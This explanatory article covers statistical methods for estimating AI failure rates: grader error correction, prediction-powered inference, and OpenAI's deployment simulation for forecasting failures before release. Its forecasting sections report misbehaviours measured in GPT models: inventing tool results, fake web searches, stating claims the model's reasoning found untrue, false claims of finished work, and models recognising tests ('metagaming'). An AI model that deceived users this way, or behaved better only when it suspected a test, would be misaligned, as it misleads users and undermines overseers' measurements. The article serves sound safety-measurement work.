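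The forecasts missed by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of the same forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the rest must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. One likely reason for these large misses is that ten prompts are a small basis for a trend, and a different test set would have a different top ten.

The method also assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution, so it can't predict what happens when users change their behaviour. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues measured the chance of one specific harmful text, or of a key word in it, because measuring the chance of any harmful answer took too much computation. Importance sampling could make that broader measurement practical. Angell and colleagues used their estimates for 30% of the reworded questions to predict the worst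 cases among the other 70%, with good results.

Even if the riskiest prompt is unlikely to cause a bad answer, small risks add up across many prompts. If 100,000 prompts each have a one-in-a-million chance of a bad answer, there is about a 10% chance of at least one. Jones and colleagues therefore also use the extrapolated values to forecast the chance of at least one bad answer across all the prompts.

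### Mixing targeted and random samples

Developers often have a random sample for measuring a rate and a separate set of outputs that someone found by looking for problems. Combining the two without weights can give a meaningless rate. *RealCompanion* (Behnam, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined 27,218 messages between ten people and an AI companion to learn how often a reply needs information from before the current thread. In a random sample of 1,169 messages, 3.4% needed such a reply. The researchers had also searched for messages of this kind to get enough examples to study. Pooling the two sets gives 26.4%, nearly eight times the rate in the random sample.

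Their rule is to estimate how often something happens only from the random sample, and to state which sample every rate comes from. The targeted set is still useful for comparing how two systems handle the cases that need older information.

Developers can relax the rule if they know how likely each output was to be selected for each sample. Suppose one random sample takes 1 in 1,000 of all outputs, and another takes 1 in 10 flagged outputs. A flagged output then has a chance of 1 − 0.999 × 0.9, or about 10.1%, of appearing in at least one sample, while an unflagged output has a chance of 0.1%. After removing duplicates, the developer can weight each output by 1 divided by its chance of appearing. When red-teamers collect outputs by following hunches, those chances are unknown, so weighting can't correct for how the outputs were chosen.

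How much a targeted sample helps also depends on how strongly the signal predicts failure. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, used language models to look for ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse. ChatGPT was about twice as likely to break OpenAI's rules for model behaviour in these conversations. This is a reasonable way to find unexpected problems, which was the purpose of the work, but it would barely improve an estimate of the rate. Suppose 10% of conversations show a worsening mood, and 2% of those contain a broken rule, compared with 1% of the rest. Dividing the gradings between the two groups in the best possible way would reduce the variance of the estimate by less than 2% compared with a simple random sample of the same size, while dividing them evenly would raise it by about 50%.

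The developer knows which outputs received user complaints, so it can treat those outputs as a stratum even though complaints are not a probability sample. Suppose a million replies drew 1,000 complaints, and graders check all 1,000 and confirm 300 failures. The developer also grades 5,000 random replies from the other 999,000 and finds 22 failures, or 0.44%. The overall estimate is 0.001 × 30% + 0.999 × 0.44% = 0.47%. Pooling the 6,000 gradings without weights would give 5.4%.

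For this to work, the developer has to set a deadline for complaints before drawing the random sample. A reply that receives a complaint after the deadline stays in the group without complaints, even if the developer now knows it was bad.

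## Correcting for graders that make mistakes

Every estimate so far has treated the grades as correct, but graders miss some failures and flag some outputs that are fine. Language models, which do most large-scale grading, make both mistakes. Grading more outputs does not correct for this, because the grader keeps making both mistakes at about the same rates.

### How grading errors change the measured rate

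A grader's sensitivity (s) is the share of real failures that it marks as failures. Its false positive rate (f) is the share of clean outputs, meaning those that don't fail, that it wrongly marks as failures. Many papers give the specificity instead, which is 1 − f. If the true failure rate is p, the average measured rate is

m = sp + f(1 − p)

Suppose 1% of outputs fail, and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%. Among 10,000 outputs, it catches 90 of the 100 failures and wrongly flags 198 of the 9,900 clean outputs. The measured rate is 288 / 10,000, or 2.88%, nearly three times the true rate. With a million graded outputs, the 95% interval would be narrow, from 2.85% to 2.91%, but would still exclude the true rate of 1%.

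False positives matter most when failures are rare, because there are more clean outputs to misjudge. Dobi and colleagues calculate that at a true rate of 0.1%, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all flagged outputs false alarms. When failures are common, missed failures matter more. The grader in the example overstates any true rate below 16.7% and understates any rate above it.

A grader that gets many individual verdicts wrong can still give a reasonable overall rate if its false positives and false negatives partly cancel out. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checked whether items that language models recommended were in a catalogue. The grader made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, but its measured rate was off by only 4 percentage points.

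### The Rogan-Gladen correction

In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a way to correct disease rates from imperfect screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that grade other models. Subtracting f from both sides of the equation above gives m − f = (s − f)p, so

p = (m − f) / (s − f)

In the example, this is (0.0288 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.0088 / 0.88, or 1%.

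The denominator, s − f, is Youden's J, a standard measure of a test's quality. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flags failures and clean outputs at the same rate. When J is close to 0, dividing by it magnifies any error in the numerator.

The correction can't recover failures if the grader flags nothing, because with m = 0 the formula gives zero or a negative number. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations with transaction agents in which the grader reported no defects but human reviewers confirmed 23. The error rates must also refer to the same unit as the measured rate. That grader caught about one in five patterns of defects, so that figure can't be used to correct a measured rate of defective turns.

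### The human-checked sample limits the precision

Developers rarely know s and f, so they estimate them by comparing the grader's verdicts with human labels. If the grader has checked n outputs, and the human-labelled sample contains n₀ clean outputs and n₁ failures, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[ m(1 − m)/n + (1 − p)² f(1 − f)/n₀ + p² s(1 − s)/n₁ ] / (s − f)²

The table shows how much each part contributes to the standard error in the example.

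| Source of error | Sample | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Measured rate | 100,000 graded outputs | 0.06 |
| False positive rate | 500 clean outputs | 0.70 |
| Sensitivity | 100 failures | 0.03 |

For a true rate of 1%, the total is about 0.7 points. Grading a million outputs instead of 100,000 would barely change it. Reducing the false-positive part to 0.1 points would take about 25,000 clean outputs with human labels.

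Among 500 clean outputs, the grader flags ten on average, but about 8% of the time it flags 15 or more. The estimate of f is then at least 3%, above the measured 2.88%, so the corrected failure rate is negative. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* has a more extreme case, a film catalogue for which the specificity was estimated from just three human-labelled items and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

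Correcting the rate can make it less accurate when there are very few labels. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) cites a 2003 analysis by Greiner that found this for disease surveys. In the example, the corrected rate has a larger expected squared error than the raw 2.88% if the developer has fewer than about 70 clean outputs to estimate f.

The confidence interval must account for the uncertainty in s and f. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this in a study of how often two reviewers of a scientific paper raise similar points. The classifier that compared the points recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar ones. With so few labelled pairs, its false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 9%. To calculate the interval, the researchers resampled the 82 papers 10,000 times, each time drawing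 new values of s and f from the ranges consistent with the labelled pairs.

Lee and colleagues use a formula instead, and add one success and one failure to the counts used to estimate each of s and f. In simulations with 1,000 graded outputs and 200 human labels, their 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, whatever the true rate. Intervals around the uncorrected rate almost never contained it, except at a few true rates where the grader's errors cancelled out.

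### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the average error without estimating s and f. The developer calculates the grader's failure rate in a large sample, then subtracts its average error in a smaller random sample that people have also labelled:

p̂ = grader's rate in the large sample − (grader's rate − human rate in the small sample)

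Suppose the grader flags 2.88% of 100,000 outputs. In a random sample of 1,000 more, it flags 29 while people find 10 failures, so it overstates the failure rate in that sample by 1.9 percentage points. The corrected estimate of the failure rate is 2.88% − 1.9%, or 0.98%.

This estimate is unbiased if the two samples come from the same traffic, but it can be less precise than the human labels alone. A newer version, PPI++, lets the developer choose how much weight to give the grader:

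p̂ = human rate + λ × (grader's rate in the large sample − grader's rate in the small sample)

With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it uses only the human labels. In the example, the best λ is about 0.31. The table compares the methods when people label 1,000 random outputs and the grader labels 100,000.

| Method | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Grader alone | 0.05, plus a bias of 1.88 |
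| Rogan-Gladen | 0.52 |
| PPI | 0.46 |
| Human labels alone | 0.31 |
| PPI++ | 0.27 |

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that in large samples PPI has a lower variance than Rogan-Gladen unless the grader is perfect, and that PPI++ with the best λ does at least as well as PPI. In large samples, PPI++ with the best λ also can't do worse than the human labels alone, because setting λ to zero gives the estimate from those labels.

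How much PPI++ helps depends on ρ², the squared correlation between the grader's labels and people's. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives the effective number of human labels as

n_eff = n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

where n is the number of outputs that people labelled and N is the total number of outputs. In the example, ρ² is 0.27, so 1,000 human labels are worth about 1,370. If half of all outputs failed, the same grader would have a ρ² of 0.78, and the labels would be worth about 4,400. At a failure rate of 0.1%, ρ² would be only 0.04. A high Youden's J (0.88 for this grader) therefore doesn't guarantee that a grader will be much help with rare failures.

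### Tests on real grades

Chen and colleagues tested the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. They used between 414 and 494 votes for each of three pairs of models and gave the methods a tenth of those votes. The graders, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, agreed poorly with the voters, with J between 0.14 and 0.46. The table shows the width of the 90% intervals for the share of votes that one model won.

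| Method | Average width |
|---|---|
| PPI++ | 0.27 to 0.30 |
| PPI | 0.35 to 0.44 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.76 to 0.96 |

A Rogan-Gladen interval that covers most of the range from 0 to 1 is too wide to be useful. The textbook interval from the 41 to 49 human votes alone would be about 0.24 to 0.26 wide, so even with PPI++, adding these graders did not narrow the interval.

Other tests on human preferences also found little benefit. In *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), with 100 or 400 human labels, PPI gave much wider intervals than the labels alone, and PPI++ gave only slightly narrower ones. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports only a marginal gain from PPI++ with 100 to 500 human labels, because the language model's preferences correlated weakly with people's.

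Lee and colleagues got better results from Rogan-Gladen when they used GPT-4.1-mini to grade six older models on Chatbot Arena. Their 95% intervals were 0.18 to 0.27 wide and contained the true value 95% to 99% of the time. However, for a comparison involving Alpaca-13B, none of the seven graders they assessed was accurate enough for Rogan-Gladen to do better than using the same number of human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, which is an easier test.

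By their formula, a grader that is equally accurate on failures and clean outputs must be at least 85% accurate for the correction to beat human labels alone when the failure rate is 50%, and at least 99% accurate when the failure rate is 1%.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* estimates p, s and f together but restricts s and f to ranges that are plausible given the human labels. The restriction adds a small bias but reduces variance. On data about toxic comments and unsafe answers, the method reduced squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods. Estimating separate error rates for outputs where the grader was more or less confident increased the reduction to about 30%, with the largest gains when human labels were scarce.

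### Reusing human labels when traffic changes

The case for Rogan-Gladen is stronger when a developer wants to reuse old human labels. PPI assumes that the grader's average error is the same in the old and new samples, but that error depends on the share of outputs that fail. Rogan-Gladen only assumes that s and f stay the same.

Suppose the true failure rate rises from 1% to 2%, the grader's s and f don't change, and the developer still uses last month's human labels. The grader's measured rate rises from 2.88% to 3.76%.

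| Method | Estimate after the true rate rises to 2% |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | 2.00% |
| PPI | 1.88% |
| PPI++ | 1.27% |

PPI++ does worst because it gives the grader little weight and relies mostly on the old human labels. With old labels, it captures only a fraction ρ² (here 27%) of any change in the failure rate.

Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. They kept the tested model's accuracy at 50% but varied its accuracy in the human-labelled sample from 25% to 75%. Rogan-Gladen remained unbiased, while PPI did not. Chen and colleagues, who recommend PPI++, leave changes in traffic to future work. PPI++ is therefore the better choice if people label a random sample of each month's traffic. If the labels are old, only Rogan-Gladen can track a change in the failure rate, and only if the grader's error rates haven't changed too.

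### Which outputs people should label

When collecting new labels, the developer can learn much more from them by choosing how many flagged and unflagged outputs people check. For yes-or-no labels, Chen and colleagues show that PPI++ is equivalent in large samples to post-stratification, with flagged and unflagged outputs as the two strata.

A random sample of 1,000 outputs contains only about 29 flagged ones. Neyman allocation would instead assign people about 300 flagged outputs and 700 unflagged ones. If they find 94 failures among the flagged outputs and one among the unflagged, the estimate is

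0.0288 × 94/300 + 0.9712 × 1/700 = 1.04%

The standard error falls from 0.27 to 0.14 points. The next table shows how many human labels the developer needs to estimate the 1% rate to within 0.2 points with 95% confidence, assuming a very large number of grader labels.

| Design | Human labels needed |
|---|---|
| Random sample, human labels alone | 9,500 |
| Random sample, PPI++ | 6,900 |
| Quotas for flagged and unflagged outputs | 1,900 |

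So in this example, the grader helps far more by showing people where to look than by adding its own labels to the estimate.

About half the time, the 700 unflagged outputs will contain no failures, and the variance then needs the same adjustment as for any other stratum without failures.

The quotas also distort the raw counts. In this sample, the grader flagged 94 of the 95 failures and 206 of the 905 clean outputs, which would give a sensitivity of 99% and a false positive rate of 23%. The developer has to weight the labelled outputs to estimate s and f correctly.

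If the developer wants to reuse the labels with Rogan-Gladen, the relevant division is between real failures and clean outputs. When failures are rare, nearly all the labels should go to clean outputs, because a 1-point mistake in f changes the corrected rate 99 times as much as a 1-point mistake in s. The best ratio in the example is about 46 clean outputs to one failure. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot sample, such as ten outputs of each kind, and then using

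n₀/n₁ = (1/m − 1) × √(f/(1 − s))

With the true error rates, this gives a ratio of 15 to one, which raises the variance by only about 3%. But ten clean outputs are too few to estimate a false positive rate of 2% well, so the ratio calculated from the pilot may be very different. The failures also can't all come from outputs the grader flagged, since its sensitivity on those is 100% by definition.

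### How few labels are too few

Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each condition, such as each model or prompt in a comparison. His software doesn't report corrected results with fewer than 15. In his simulations, which covered yes-or-no labels, continuous scores and five-point ratings, the gain from using the grader became worthwhile when ρ² reached about 0.4. At that level, the corrected estimate was about as precise as one from 1.5 times as many human labels alone. For random samples, he advises against using the grader at all when ρ² is below 0.2, but a grader with a low ρ² can still be useful for setting quotas.

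For rare failures, 30 labels are far too few. In the example, the grader and the human labels have a 53% chance of agreeing on all 30. PPI would then subtract nothing and report the uncorrected 2.88%, as if the grader were perfect. When a sample shows perfect agreement, Arawjo suggests adding two made-up items to the labelled set, one false positive and one false negative, and disclosing them.

A grader that agrees closely with people can still need correction. In one of Arawjo's simulations, the grader and people agreed on yes-or-no labels with a Cohen's κ of 0.81, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Researchers often call this level "almost perfect", but tests on the grader's raw labels still showed a difference between two identical conditions about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

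### When the grader's errors differ between groups

All these examples use the same error rates for every output, but code may be harder to grade than chat. Suppose 1% of chats and 1% of coding tasks fail, and the grader catches 90% of the failures in both. Its false positive rate is 1% for chat and 5% for code, so it measures a failure rate of 1.89% for chat and 5.85% for code.

| Coding tasks' share of traffic | True rate | Measured rate | Rogan-Gladen with last month's pooled error rates | Rogan-Gladen for each group |
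|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (last month) | 1% | 2.68% | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| 40% (this month) | 1% | 3.47% | 1.90% | 1.00% |

The measured rate has risen by almost a third, although nothing has got worse. The pooled correction enlarges this false increase, making the failure rate appear to have almost doubled. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating s and f separately for each group, correcting each group's rate and then combining the results. This requires enough human-labelled clean outputs in every group. Even with a perfect grader, a change in the traffic mix can change the overall rate if the groups' true rates differ.

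A similar problem can affect comparisons between models. Fiedler compared two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known answers. By those answers, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. Mistral Large was the grader for the results below.

| Method | Gemma's lead over Qwen (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw grades | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
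| Rogan-Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The grader was much worse at judging Gemma's answers (J = 0.09) than Qwen's (J = 0.38). If the correction uses the same error rates for both models, the false positive rate cancels out and the correction divides the raw difference by J. With Qwen's J, −12.7 becomes about −33. A shared correction can make a wrong result look more decisive, but it can't reverse the sign. PPI++ got the direction right, but its interval didn't contain the true difference either.

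Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and a confidence interval for the difference between them. If the interval is far from zero, the models shouldn't share error rates. But an interval that includes zero doesn't prove that sharing is safe. On maths questions, the interval included zero, but the shared correction turned a true lead of 0.3 points into a deficit of 8.9 points.

Differences in style can cause the same problem. Arawjo gives an example with synthetic data in which a new prompt produces shorter and better feedback, but the grader gives longer answers higher grades. The raw grades show no difference between the prompts. After PPI with 15 human labels for each prompt, the new prompt leads by 1.43 points out of 25, close to the true gain of 1.5.

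Dobi and colleagues warn that, under risk-based sampling, error rates from a convenient set of labelled examples will give the wrong correction if the grader makes more mistakes on risky or widely seen content. The developer needs to weight the labelled examples in the same way as the traffic.

### When people disagree

These corrections make the grader's rate match what the human labellers would report, including their mistakes. If the labellers catch 95% of failures but wrongly flag 0.5% of clean outputs, they will report a true rate of 1% as 1.45%. Corrections based on their labels will not bring the estimate closer to 1%.

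Some disagreements come from mistakes, which a second labeller or an expert can resolve. Others arise because the rule is open to interpretation. Lee and colleagues treat human labels as the truth and assume that labellers have settled their disagreements, but they note that for subjective judgements the target may have to be a distribution of human opinions. For example, a developer could estimate the average share of labellers who would call an output a failure. If two out of three do, the output counts as 0.67. PPI can use these scores directly, whereas the basic Rogan-Gladen formula needs yes-or-no labels.

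Arawjo recommends using a grader alongside human labels only if people agree well with each other. He also asks researchers to report that agreement and explain how they combined the ratings. Labellers should work without seeing the grader's verdict. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* showed labellers the verdict, which may have made the grader look more accurate than it was.

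### Changing the grader or the model

A new version of the grader can change the measured rate even if the product hasn't changed. If an update cuts the false positive rate in the example from 2% to 1%, the measured rate falls from 2.88% to 1.89%. The developer can calculate the new error rates by running the new grader on stored outputs that people have already labelled. As Fiedler notes, this needs no new human labels. Running both versions on the same month of traffic also shows how much of the change comes from the grader.

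If the grader runs on another company's servers, its behaviour may change without notice. The developer should use a fixed version where possible and regularly regrade the same set of outputs to detect changes. Arawjo recommends reporting the grader's exact version, prompt and settings. He also advises against improving the prompt with the labels used later to correct for the grader's errors, because the grader will then make unusually few errors on those outputs and the correction will be too small.

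Replacing the model that produces the outputs takes more work, because the developer needs some new human labels even to check that the grader's old error rates still hold.

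## Forecasting failure rates before release

A developer has to decide whether a new model is safe enough to release before the model has any live traffic to sample. The developer can test it on a fixed set of difficult prompts, or replay old conversations through it and count the failures.

### What hard prompts measure

OpenAI's main test sets for disallowed content consist of real ChatGPT conversations that earlier models handled badly. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report OpenAI published with the model, describes error rates on these sets as "not representative of average production traffic".

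The failure rate in use depends on how often each kind of prompt comes up and how often the model fails on it. A test set of hard prompts doesn't show how often each kind comes up, so a new model can do better on the test and still fail more often in use. Suppose 0.1% of messages are hard prompts. The old model fails on 20% of those and on 0.01% of ordinary messages, which makes about 30 failures per 100,000 messages. The new model fails on 10% of the hard prompts, half the old rate, but on 0.05% of ordinary messages, which doubles the total to about 60 per 100,000.

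Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the share of unsafe replies to hard prompts about sexual content fell from 6.6% to 3.9%. But in ChatGPT traffic, Williams and colleagues found that the rate of disallowed sexual content rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 turns.

Hard prompts can also make a new model look better than it is, because they target older models' weaknesses. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results for a set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) and notes that earlier models are expected to score lower, since the prompts were built to defeat them.

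OpenAI still relies on hard prompts for rare, severe risks, which a random sample would probably miss.

### Replaying old conversations

Williams and colleagues call their alternative deployment simulation. It works as follows:

1. The team samples user turns uniformly from recent conversations with the old model and keeps each conversation up to that point.
2. It removes the old model's reply and has the new model write one.
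3. An automated audit searches the new replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and the team adds any it finds to its list.
4. A grader labels each new reply for every behaviour on the list. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast for that behaviour.
5. The team freezes the forecasts and the grader's instructions.
6. After the release, the same grader labels a random sample of real replies from the new model, and the team compares the two rates.

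Using the same grader for the forecast and the outcome makes the comparison fair, but it can make the forecast look too accurate. Suppose that with perfect grading, the forecast would be 5 failures per 100,000 replies and the outcome would be 20. A grader that catches every failure but wrongly flags one clean reply in 2,000 would give about 55 and 70. The forecast would then appear to be off by a factor of 1.3 instead of 4.

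The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. Roughly 200,000 came from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 came from GPT-5.4. All four were "Thinking" models, which reason before they answer. For GPT-5.4, the team forecast the rates of 20 behaviours. Eleven were types of disallowed content, and most of the others were types of deception.

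Besides API traffic and conversations with attachments, the team excluded Temporary Chats, ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, OpenAI employees, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The forecasts therefore provide little information about business use.

The simulation also covers only one reply per conversation. If the new model leads users to write different follow-up messages, the forecast won't reflect that. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and saw no meaningful improvement.

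### Predicting which failures will rise or fall

The simplest use of a forecast is to predict whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Hard-prompt results were available for nine content categories across three changes of model, giving 27 cases.

| Cases | Simulation right | Hard prompts right |
|---|---|---|
| Rate in traffic changed at least 1.5 times | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| Rate changed less than that | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
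| All | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 |

Simulation's clear lead in the first row comes partly from extremism, which accounts for three of the six misses by hard prompts. No model failed any extremism prompt, so the test predicted no change. Without extremism, simulation was right in 17 of 24 cases and hard prompts in 16 of 24. A test that every model passes is a weakness, but a developer could fix it by writing harder prompts.

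Only four of the 13 large changes came from GPT-5.4, the one release the team forecast without knowing the outcome. Simulation got all four right and hard prompts got two.

Before release, a developer also can't know which rates will change by a factor of at least 1.5, only which ones the simulation predicts will. According to the published rates, the simulation predicted a change that large in 12 of the 27 cases. It got the direction right in ten of the 12, and in seven of those ten the rate did change by at least that much. These predictions are useful as warnings, but a developer that acted on all of them would often be reacting to a change that turned out to be small or in the opposite direction.

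### Simulation against assuming no change

The simplest forecast is that the new model will fail as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, this forecast was about as accurate as the simulation. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, in failures per 100,000 turns.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in traffic | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
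| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Stating as fact something its reasoning indicated was untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The worst forecasting error was for calculator hacking, the fake web searches that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The forecast was that the problem had almost disappeared, but it had tripled. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

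The error for each behaviour is the larger of the forecast and actual rates divided by the smaller. The median error over the 20 behaviours was about 1.48 for the simulation and 1.53 for forecasts that assumed no change.

Their formal test uses a different score. If the forecast is p and the grader finds K failures in N replies, the score is

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

A lower score means the forecast made the observed count less surprising. The team calculated the difference in score between the two methods for each behaviour and averaged the differences. It then recalculated the average for every possible combination of signs on those differences, about a million combinations. If neither method were better, each combination would be equally likely. About 66% of the combinations favoured the simulation at least as strongly as the real result did (p = 0.66), so the test gives no evidence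 that simulation forecasts better than assuming no change.

This score gives common behaviours the most influence. One bad forecast, for untrue statements, accounted for more than the simulation's entire deficit, but correctly predicting the rise in false claims about tools nearly offset that loss. With only 20 behaviours, one or two can determine the result.

The simulation's forecast was closer than a forecast of no change for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for 3 of the 9 others. Williams and colleagues emphasise the first group because large changes matter most for a release decision. But selecting behaviours whose rates changed guarantees that a forecast of no change will do badly, so 8 of 11 is weaker evidence for the simulation than it looks.

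The simulation's forecasts were closer than the hard-prompt forecasts for six of the nine categories, but the hard-prompt forecasts were a fairly weak baseline. To turn test results into rates, the team fitted a line for each category, on a logarithmic scale, through the results for three earlier models, which are very few points for this. The method forecast 0.1 extremist replies per 100,000 turns, and the actual rate was 4.6.

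The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

| Forecasts | p-value against no change | p-value against hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, outcomes still unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
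| After correcting errors | 0.66 | 0.047 |

After looking at the outcomes, the team found two errors. Someone had entered GPT-5.2's rate of untrue statements as 74 instead of 267.7, and a programming mistake had weakened the hard-prompt forecasts. Both errors had favoured the simulation. Williams and colleagues say nobody should treat the final result against hard prompts as confirmatory, even though its p-value is below the usual 0.05 threshold, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. The forecasts actually made before the release passed neither test.

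Press coverage can make the forecasts look better. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports the 12 of 13 and 7 of 13 as 92% and 54%, but omits the comparison with a forecast of no change.

### Old conversations or an unfaithful environment

A forecast can be wrong because people talk to the new model about different things, or because the new model behaves differently in the simulation. Let d(c) be the share of traffic that starts with conversation c, and Q(c) the chance that the new model's next reply is bad. Then

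forecast = Σ d_old(c) × Q_simulated(c)

actual rate = Σ d_new(c) × Q_real(c)

After the release, Williams and colleagues could separate the two causes by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. The replay gives a third rate, Σ d_new(c) × Q_simulated(c). Comparing it with the forecast isolates the effect of using old conversations, and comparing it with the actual rate isolates the effect of the environment.

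Suppose the forecast is 10 per 100,000, the replay of the new conversations gives 12, and the actual rate is 30. The old conversations account for a factor of 1.2 and the environment for a factor of 2.5, so the forecast is a third of the actual rate. If the two errors push in opposite directions, they partly cancel, and the forecast can be right by luck.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the simulated replies with different software than ChatGPT runs on, a problem they say they have since fixed.

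That would be good news, because a developer can fix its software more easily than it can predict what users will ask. Using only the most recent conversations might also help, since failure rates vary from week to week even when the model stays the same. But all four releases were versions of the same chat product. If a new model comes with a tool users haven't had before, old conversations won't contain requests for it.

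A developer can check the simulation environment before a release by simulating the old model, whose actual rates it already knows. The simulation estimated GPT-5.2's harassment rate at 37.6 per 100,000, but the rate in traffic was 56.0. It estimated GPT-5.4's rate at 36.5, which is 3% lower than its estimate for GPT-5.2. Applying that 3% fall to the real rate of 56.0 gives a forecast of 54.4, much closer to GPT-5.4's actual rate of 63.4 than the simulated 36.5. The same adjustment across all nine content categories would have reduced the median error from about 1.5 to 1.25, although it would have made some forecasts worse. Nobody registered this adjustment in advance, so it needs testing on another release.

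### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI has since adopted a similar idea. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) compares simulations of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the GPT-5.6 family, so any distortion that affects both models equally cancels out.

The forecast harassment rate for Sol was 8.6 per 100,000 turns, 85% lower than the 56 per 100,000 (0.056%) that OpenAI had forecast for GPT-5.5 in April. Most of the gap probably comes from changes in how OpenAI measures harassment, because the July simulations showed no significant difference in harassment between the two models.

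Both figures are for the model without the additional filters OpenAI runs in its products, so users should see fewer violations than forecast.

For ChatGPT, the July comparison showed four statistically significant changes. Disallowed sexual content rose by 40%, although the average over all content categories barely changed. Bad replies on mental health fell by about 40%, false claims of finished work by about 30%, and concealed uncertainty by 10%. OpenAI tested each of the 20 behaviours at a 10% significance level without correcting for the number of tests, so on average up to two would appear to have changed by chance.

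OpenAI also reports that when the simulation was used to reproduce GPT-5.5's known rates, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. Random variation could explain most of the errors for disallowed content, but several of those for misaligned behaviour were too large. Since these median errors are larger than 10%, a predicted 10% fall in concealed uncertainty is credible only if the simulation distorts both models' rates almost equally.

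The July card doesn't check the April forecasts for GPT-5.5 against what happened. OpenAI says it had changed the simulation too much for a fair comparison and will prioritize such checks in future. The missing check is a serious gap, because the main advantage of a forecast is that later data can prove it wrong. A developer can avoid the problem by keeping the old grader and settings and rerunning them on the new traffic, even after moving to a better version.

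The safety and alignment sections of September's Astra card include a forecast for coding agents, but no forecast for ChatGPT traffic and no check of the July forecasts.

### Whether the model can tell that it is in a test

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises, or suspects, that it is being tested. If it then behaves better than it otherwise would, the measured failure rate will be too low. Replayed conversations should reduce this problem because real users wrote them.

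Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's behaviour in real traffic, simulated traffic and a range of conventional tests. They measured the model's awareness of being tested in three ways. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 judged whether each transcript came from a test. One monitor searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and another searched for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about grading or oversight.

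| Measure | Real traffic | Simulated traffic | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged to be a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% in alignment tests, 0% in capability tests |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76.0% |

The 5% in the first row consists of false alarms, often from users who were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. The simulation looked no more like a test than real traffic did.

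The contrast with conventional tests is partly due to format. The judging model relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. The comparison also left out OpenAI's own hard prompts, which come from real conversations too. OpenAI says its tests drawn from production traffic don't have this problem. Lower awareness is therefore a reason to use real conversations, whether the developer samples them at random or selects the hard ones.

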